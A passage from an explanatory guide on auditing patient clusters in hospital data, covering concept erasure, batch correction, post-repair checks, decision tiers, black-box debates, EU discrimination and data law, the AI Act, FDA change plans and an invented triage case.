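K-means can still separate images by hospital after LEACE, which only prevents linear classifiers from doing so. Suppose one number represents each image. Hospital A has two scanners, which put half its images at −2 and half at 2, and hospital B's images are all at 0. Both hospitals average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but k-means with three groups puts hospital B's images in a group of their own.

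In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an attribute remains after erasure. They tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, a linear classifier identified the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

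### When the trait and the disease go together

He and colleagues also ran tests on chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The legitimate task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

Because of this link, erasing the tube category conflicts with detecting collapsed lungs. A perfect detector would score 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average score would be 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without one, but erasure requires the two averages to be equal. One way to equalize them is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube. A patient with a tube and a collapsed lung then scores only 0.23, while a healthy patient scores 0. The correction also makes the tube easier to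 detect among patients with the same diagnosis, because those with a tube now score 0.77 lower than those without one.

He and colleagues prove that no linear score can escape this conflict. When a trait and a diagnosis are linked, erasing the trait from the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the trait detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore propose a variant that equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis. These are the AUCs for one of their image models:

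| What the classifier looks for | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The variant hid the tube about as well as LEACE did and lost much less of the linear signal for the diagnosis, but neither hid the tube well. Another method subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the trait. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier for a neural network to detect, raising the network's score by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the figures for that group are uncertain.

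The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common audits, and only a test within each diagnosis showed that they reveal information beyond the diagnosis itself. In the first audit, a linear classifier trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, but the formula guarantees that score. In the second, the best attack on all the images together scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing extra.

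Nonlinear erasure aims to prevent stronger classifiers from detecting the trait too. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each embedding into a code and another to rebuild the embedding from the code plus the trait. A penalty discourages any dependence between the code and the trait. If both the rebuilding and the independence were perfect, the code would contain everything except the trait. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the trait, which fails for chest tubes and collapsed lungs because the two often occur together. Training may also fall short of perfect rebuilding or independence.

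Stronger erasure also tends to remove more of the other information in the embedding. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the trait became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the embedding. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that methods meant to stop every possible classifier from recovering the trait often lose a good deal of useful information.

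### Correcting for the hospital

Researchers who combine data from several laboratories call the technical differences between them batch effects. For images from several hospitals, the simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average embedding from the embeddings of all its images. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues tried this on 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026). After the correction, the hospitals no longer formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map.

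The correction was less complete than it looked on the map. A classifier using each slide's 15 nearest neighbours identified the correct hospital 91% of the time before the correction and 71% afterwards. Always guessing the largest hospital would have been right 52% of the time. Harsher corrections reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 57% and 59% but did not improve cancer detection. The simple correction changed the AUC for cancer by between −0.002 and +0.009, depending on the classifier. It does need little data, since ten unlabelled slides were enough to add a new hospital.

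Subtracting averages is riskier when hospitals treat different patients. Suppose that 90 of hospital A's 100 patients have cancer, compared with 10 of hospital B's 100. A single number represents each image, 10 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, and the scanners are identical. K-means with two groups separates the cancers perfectly. The hospital averages are 9 and 1, and subtracting them gives:

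| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 (90 patients) | 9 (10 patients) |
| Healthy | −9 (10 patients) | −1 (90 patients) |

Most cancer patients in A are now close to most healthy patients in B. The best two-group split by k-means separates either B's ten cancer patients or A's ten healthy patients from everyone else, and both splits are equally good. The data had no batch effect before the correction, so the correction removed only biological differences. In the Korean data, the share of cancer slides ranged only from 29% to 49%, which may be why the correction did little harm there.

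The ConDo method, from *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (McCarter, 2026), avoids this by looking for a single correction that makes cells of the same type match across laboratories. It leaves differences in the mix of cell types alone. In the hospital example, cancer images already match across hospitals, as do healthy images, so ConDo would correct nothing.

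ConDo outperformed the other methods that return corrected gene measurements on five of six collections of gene-activity data, counting the better of two ConDo versions for each collection. One version alone outperformed ComBat, the main competing method, on four. But ConDo only works if the types of at least some cells are already known, which is a serious limitation for a hospital that is clustering patients to discover types.

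ComBat estimates how each laboratory shifts and stretches each measurement, and reverses both. Its record on embeddings is mixed. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* calls it a promising solution for tissue images. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* by training cancer classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis coincided more and more often. Across six image models, four datasets and two kinds of classifier, ComBat lowered the overall score in 34 of the 48 combinations. The average change was −0.63 percentage points, and individual results ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5. For brain scans, *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that ComBat made the site harder to predict but left traces of it, and hardly affected the prediction of diagnoses.

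Correction can still help. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* that correcting embeddings considerably reduced, but did not eliminate, diagnostic errors caused by the hospital.

Changing the model itself may work better. Kauffmann and colleagues did this by removing the text-sensitive feature maps from CLIP. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, further training on matched patches of tissue raised the newer Robustness Index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. On one of the datasets, though, neighbouring images became slightly less likely to share a diagnosis. For this training, the hospital needs access to the model and a collection of the same tissue processed in several ways.

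### The check after repair

Whichever repair the hospital chooses, the overseer should test the result as if it were a new system:

1. **Refit the clusters.** Run the whole clustering again on the repaired data instead of assigning patients to the old centroids.
2. **Search for the trait with a stronger probe.** Use a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier as well as a linear one, on patients who played no part in the repair. Repeat the search within each diagnosis.
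3. **Look for a successor.** Find out where the old group's members went and how the hospital now treats them.
4. **Measure the loss on the legitimate task.** Compare accuracy before and after, separately for patients with and without the trait.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the example of the three facts, 65 patients were in the group that was 67% minority. After the hospital deletes the fact about the eastern districts, a new group might form from the 144 patients for whom both remaining facts are true. This group would contain every member of the old one, and half of its members would belong to the minority. It would still look like a different group, because the overlap between the two is 65/144, or 0.45, and the hospital might require 0.5 before it keeps a group's name. The overseer should therefore calculate both the overlap and the share of the old members who ended up together.

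The second program may also treat the new group the way it treated the old one. If it used to move 50 of those 65 patients down the queue for a bed, the overseer should count how many it moves down now. If the count is still close to 50, the repair has changed little besides the group's number.

For the fourth step, the hospital should use the program it actually runs. On the chest X-rays, LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUC by 0.176 but the neural network's by only 0.021. The linear classifier's loss also varied between groups of patients. Its AUC for distinguishing untreated collapsed lungs from images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung fell from 0.886 to 0.808. For collapsed lungs with a tube, compared with the same images, it fell from 0.949 to 0.614.

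## Deciding whether a category may be used

The checks usually give mixed results. A group may be repeatable but hard to describe, or useful at one hospital and useless at the next. An overseer can choose between four decisions:

- **Exploration only.** Researchers may study the group, but nobody may treat a person differently because of it.
- **Use with stated limits.** Staff or software may act on the group for a named purpose, in named places, until a set date.
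- **Use after repair.** The hospital first removes a known fault, and the repaired group then has to pass the checks as if it were new.
- **Refusal.** Nobody may use the group for the proposed purpose, and the software stops sending out its number.

This scheme combines the evidence on repeatability, meaning, artefacts and sensitive traits. It does not come from a law or a published standard.

### How much evidence to ask for

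The evidence an overseer needs depends first on the category's role:

| Role | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | A manager counts the patients in each group to plan staffing | The settings and centroids, a null-model test, and a name that people can apply to new cases |
| Routing | Patients in the group see a senior doctor sooner | All of the above, plus repeatability for this group alone, a search for artefacts, and the group's make-up by sensitive traits |
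| Deciding | Patients in the group do not receive a drug | All of the above, plus results from the place of use, and a trial that compares outcomes with and without the rule |

The label "routing" can hide a decision. If only one intensive-care bed is free, moving a patient to the back of the queue means refusing them the bed.

The stakes also matter. Let p be the share of members whom an action helps, b the benefit to each of them, and h the harm to each of the others. The action does more good than harm if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which is the same as

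p > h / (b + h)

If an unneeded blood test does a ninth as much harm as a needed one does good, p must exceed 10%. If a drug harms the wrong patient as much as it helps the right one, p must exceed 50%. Suppose doctors review 50 random members of a group and find that the action would help 30 of them. The estimate is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. That is enough evidence for the blood test but not for the drug. If the doctors reviewed 500 members and found 300, the range would narrow to 56% to 64%, which would be enough for both.

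The formula leaves out whether a harm can be reversed. A hospital can stop giving unneeded blood tests as soon as it notices the mistake, but it can't undo a death. If the harm would be permanent, the overseer should ask for the evidence in the next row of the table.

### Categories that nobody can explain

Some groups predict an outcome well even though no name for them passes a test. Whether a hospital may act on such a group is part of a wider dispute about black-box models, whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow.

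Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start, because explaining a black box afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting, whereas even one error may be too many in a high-stakes decision. The paper argues that black boxes should be used for high-stakes decisions only if "absolutely necessary", and questions whether they ever are.

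A surrogate tree only approximates the clustering, so staff who read it may be wrong about who is in the group. The hospital could instead use the tree itself to decide who is in the group. Everyone would then know exactly who belongs, but the tree's group would be a new category that needs its own checks.

The opposing view is that medicine has always relied on treatments it could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Defenders of unexplained models therefore ask for evidence of results: accuracy on the exact task, data from varied places, and a trial against usual care.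 A hospital would approve a group only for specific uses, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions.

Both sides discuss a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Critics of black boxes conclude that people need to see inside a model to find such problems. Defenders answer that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who should get that care.

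The defenders' answer is right, but it sets a high standard, because "validated outcomes" must mean the outcomes of acting on the group. A test on past records would have confirmed that the asthma patients rarely died, but only a test of the decision itself, such as a trial, would have shown what happened when their care changed.

The two sides disagree about a group that works at only one site. Suppose a group predicts deaths with an AUC of 0.85 at hospital A but only 0.58, little better than chance, at hospital B. Both sides would refuse to use it at B. At A, defenders of validation would allow it as long as regular audits confirm the result. Critics would object that it must rest on something peculiar to A, and that nobody can say what would make it fail there too.

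How much this objection matters depends on how fast an audit would catch the failure. Suppose 20% of the group's members normally die, and a change in one ward's habits turns it into a group in which only 10% do. After n patients, there are on average 0.1n fewer deaths than expected. Chance variation has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4√n, so the average shortfall reaches two standard deviations after 64 patients. That takes about three weeks if the group gains 100 members a month and more than a year if it gains five, plus the time it takes to learn who died.

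Hospital A could reasonably use an unexplained group to offer extra checks if the group has many members and their outcomes are soon known. It should not use a small unexplained group to withhold treatment. Before using either, the hospital should try to build a readable score from the same measurements. If that score reaches an AUC of 0.84, the hospital has little reason to accept a group that nobody understands.

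*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a position between the two, arguing that even approximate explanations can help people understand how a black box behaves, make doctors and software more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. A rough description of a group might let a doctor notice a patient who doesn't belong, but it might also mislead the doctor. The hospital can test which it does by comparing how well doctors do with the group number alone and with the number plus the description.

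### Groups that the law does not name

Suppose the members of a group always wait longer for a doctor, but the group has no link to ethnicity, sex or any other legally protected trait. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls this an algorithmic group. Some algorithmic groups are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others depend on pixels, mouse movements or boundaries that match no human concept.

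European anti-discrimination law gives these groups little protection. The EU's Court of Justice has declined to treat obesity or chronic illness as protected grounds in their own right, and it rejected a claim based on age and sexual orientation combined. Wachter thinks it is unrealistic to expect the court to protect video gamers, let alone groups that nobody can describe.

Wachter argues that the law should protect these groups anyway, because they can suffer the harm it exists to prevent. People need to plan their lives and get basic goods such as education, loans and health care. They can do so if the criteria for a decision are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and clearly connected to the decision. A student who knows that a university looks at grades can study harder. But customers could hardly have planned for some Dutch insurers charging more for flats with certain combinations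 of numbers and letters, such as 4A.

Wachter's name for the problem is artificial immutability. People can't change their age, and in practice they can't change their membership of an algorithmic group either. This can have five causes:

- Nobody tells them about the group.
- The information they get is too vague to act on.
- The group keeps changing.
- The data come from things they don't control, such as eye movements.
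- The group corresponds to no idea that people already have.

Telling people more would solve only part of the problem, because a job applicant who learns that software tracks their eye movements still can't do much to control them.

The theory is harder to apply in medicine, where doctors rightly sort patients by things they can't change, such as a failing liver. Wachter accepts that some unchangeable traits are relevant, as eyesight is for pilots, but doesn't settle when using one is justified. So for a hospital, the main issue is whether the group is connected to medical need.

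Extending discrimination law to groups created by algorithms also faces broader objections. Discrimination claims usually compare a disadvantaged group with a better-treated one, and an algorithmic group may have no obvious counterpart. Some scholars regard arbitrary criteria as fairer than ones that follow protected traits. Almost every automated rule divides people into groups, so protecting every such group could open any threshold to challenge in court.

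Wachter's practical proposal, a "right to reasonable inferences", avoids some of these difficulties. Organizations would have to show in advance that the data are acceptable to use, that the inference is relevant, and that the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. A hospital could adopt this procedure without waiting for the law to change.

Group privacy is a related idea. Data-protection law mainly protects identifiable people, but a group may be harmed even if all its members remain anonymous. If a hospital publishes a profile of group 2 and reports that its members cost twice as much to treat, an insurer could raise prices for everyone who fits the profile without learning any patient's name.

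A right to group privacy would be hard for an algorithmic group to exercise, because its members usually don't know one another or even know that they belong, and the next refit may change who belongs. It seems more workable for the overseer to consider harm to the whole group before anyone publishes or shares its profile.

### Indirect discrimination in EU law

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. As Holstege and colleagues explain, EU law allows such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They cite a 2012 ruling against pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers in Spain, more than 80% of whom were women.

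A new cluster can trigger this test as soon as someone acts on it, even if nobody intended the effect. Take the earlier example of a group that was two thirds minority, and suppose that the hospital moves its members down the queue for a bed:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Treating the sickest patients first would qualify.
2. **Appropriate means.** The hospital would need evidence that the group's members really are less ill. A cluster that nobody has validated would probably fail here.
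3. **Necessary means.** If a severity score based directly on lab results worked as well and disadvantaged fewer minority patients, the hospital would struggle to show that it needed the cluster.

The EU directives protect some characteristics in more settings than others. The race directive covers health care, and a directive on sex covers goods and services. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment, so an older patient who objects to a triage group would have to rely mainly on national law.

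### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Hospitals may process health data to provide care, but this does not automatically let them use it for every other purpose.

A person's cluster number can become sensitive data. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. Membership in a cluster whose members all share a religion would probably be covered. It is less clear whether a cluster in which two thirds of the members belong to a minority reveals enough about any one of them.

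The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, as medical triage does. The hospital then needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

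Forming a cluster does not trigger this rule, but using its number might, even if a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a nurse's review may not count as enough human involvement if the nurse almost always follows the group number. The hospital should record how often staff depart from that number.

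These rules may change. In summer 2026, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the EU institutions were still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is being phased in, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of its deadlines. The provisions most relevant to clusters are:

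| Provision | Applies from | Would a new cluster trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, if someone uses a cluster of faces, for example, to infer one of these traits |
| Permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | 27 July 2026 | No, but it may allow the hospital to test the cluster |
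| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the system uses the cluster for such a purpose |
| The same duties for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Yes, if the cluster is part of such a product |

The ban concerns biometric data such as facial images and fingerprints, so clusters of ordinary lab results probably fall outside it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that clusters faces for another purpose and happens to separate them by race. The wording covers systems that sort people to infer such a trait, so the ban may not apply until someone uses the clusters to infer race. Biometric systems that sort people by sensitive traits but are not banned are listed as high-risk uses.

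The permission for bias checks may let a hospital use the data on sensitive traits that a t-closeness test needs. The 2026 regulation extended the permission from providers of high-risk systems to the organizations that use them, and to other AI systems. The conditions are strict:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would do the job.
- The organization uses pseudonyms, limits access and deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
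- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It records why it needed them.

The third condition could make it hard for an outside auditor to examine individual records. The auditor may be able to use totals for each group instead, like those in the Dutch student-grant audit.

For high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. Suppose doctors order fewer tests for patients in group 2. Those patients will then have more missing results when the model is next refit, which may make the group more distinct for no medical reason.

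A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Refitting the four groups each year could qualify for this exemption, but adding an unforeseen fifth group that changed who gets priority probably would not.

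Systems in use before the deadlines are exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether adding one cluster would count as a significant change.

### Planned changes to medical software in the United States

Many medical devices, including some software, need approval or clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, and important changes normally need a new submission. The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* makes an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has authorized. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

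The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. An earlier version, from 2024, covered changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. It also recommended setting acceptance criteria in advance and testing on data that generally come from several sites not used for training. Neither version is binding.

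A manufacturer could plan to refit the sepsis groups every year. It might keep the number of groups at four and release the new version only if each group shares at least 80% of its members with its predecessor and passes tests at three other hospitals. A refit that meets these conditions would not need a new submission.

A cluster that nobody foresaw is harder to cover in a plan. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a plan should contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. A plan that lets the software add any patient types it discovers would hardly meet that standard. If a newly discovered group could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission before anyone acted on it.

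The statute also prevents manufacturers from using a chain of planned changes to lower the standard for later products. If a manufacturer seeks clearance for another device because it is similar to one with planned changes, the FDA compares that device with the version that existed before the changes.

### An invented case: a triage group

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's software clusters 20,000 patients from one year and puts 1,200 of them in group 5. In that group, 1.5% died, compared with 4% of all patients. The hospital proposes raising the group's maximum wait for a senior doctor from one hour to four. This is a routing decision, but a missed emergency can't be undone, so the overseer asks for the evidence a treatment decision would need.

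**Repeatability.** The adjusted Rand index (ARI) averages 0.81 across random seeds, but it mostly reflects the large groups, so the overseer also checks group 5 alone. Two typical runs each put 1,200 patients in the group, and 900 of them are the same, so the overlap is 900/1,500, or 0.60. A quarter of the members would therefore have a different waiting time if the software had started from another seed.

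At a second hospital, the overseer compares the groups assigned using the first hospital's centroids with the groups produced by clustering the local data. The ARI is 0.24, about as low as when researchers tested the sepsis phenotypes in Europe, so the overseer refuses the proposed use at the second hospital.

The short-stay ward treated 10% of the patients (2,000 of 20,000) but supplied 62% of group 5 (744 members). This could be legitimate, since a ward for mild cases should have many patients who can safely wait. To check, the overseer splits the distances by variable. Most of the ward's members are in group 5 mainly because nobody ordered a lactate test for them, and this ward rarely orders that test.

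When the analysts remove the missing-test variable and refit, the most similar new group has 900 members, of whom 525 were in group 5. The overlap is 525/1,575, or 0.33. Removing the fault produces a largely different group, so evidence about the old group doesn't apply to the new one.

The group's low death rate may be partly due to the prompt attention that most of its members received and that the new rule would take away, as with the asthma patients. Of its members, 744 were in the short-stay ward, where the policy is that a senior doctor sees every patient within an hour, and only 6 of them died (0.8%). Among the 456 members from other wards, 12 died (2.6%). In a group of 456 typical patients, 12 or fewer deaths would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

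The overseer refuses the longer waits at both hospitals and allows exploration at the first. "Use after repair" would be premature, because the repaired group has yet to show that it means anything. The overseer writes this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Group 5, version 1, and the refitted group without the missing-test variable, version 2. Centroids, scaling and data versions are on file. |
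| Decision | Exploration only at the first hospital. Refusal at the second. |
| Purpose | To find out whether either group identifies patients who can safely wait longer. |
| Limits | Only the named research team sees the group numbers. They do not appear on staff screens or enter any other program, and nobody changes a patient's care because of them. |
| Owner | The head of emergency medicine, by name, who has the authority to stop the work. |
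| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the hospital changes its record system or its policy on lactate tests. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Another program reads the group number, a member of staff uses it in a patient's care, or the team shares it outside the hospital. |
| Conditions for a new request | An overlap of at least 0.8 across seeds, no single ward's habits explaining membership, a check of sensitive traits, and a trial of the longer wait. |

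The overseer sets these conditions before seeing any more results, so that nobody can later choose a threshold that the group happens to pass.

The trial will be the hardest condition to meet. The hospital would need about 1,530 patients with the longer wait and 1,530 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 1.5% to 3% at the 5% significance level. Group 5 gains about 1,200 patients a year, so recruitment would take more than two and a half years. The hospital could instead measure a more common outcome, such as unplanned transfer to intensive care, and stop the trial early if transfers rise. If that is also impractical, the group should stay out of triage.
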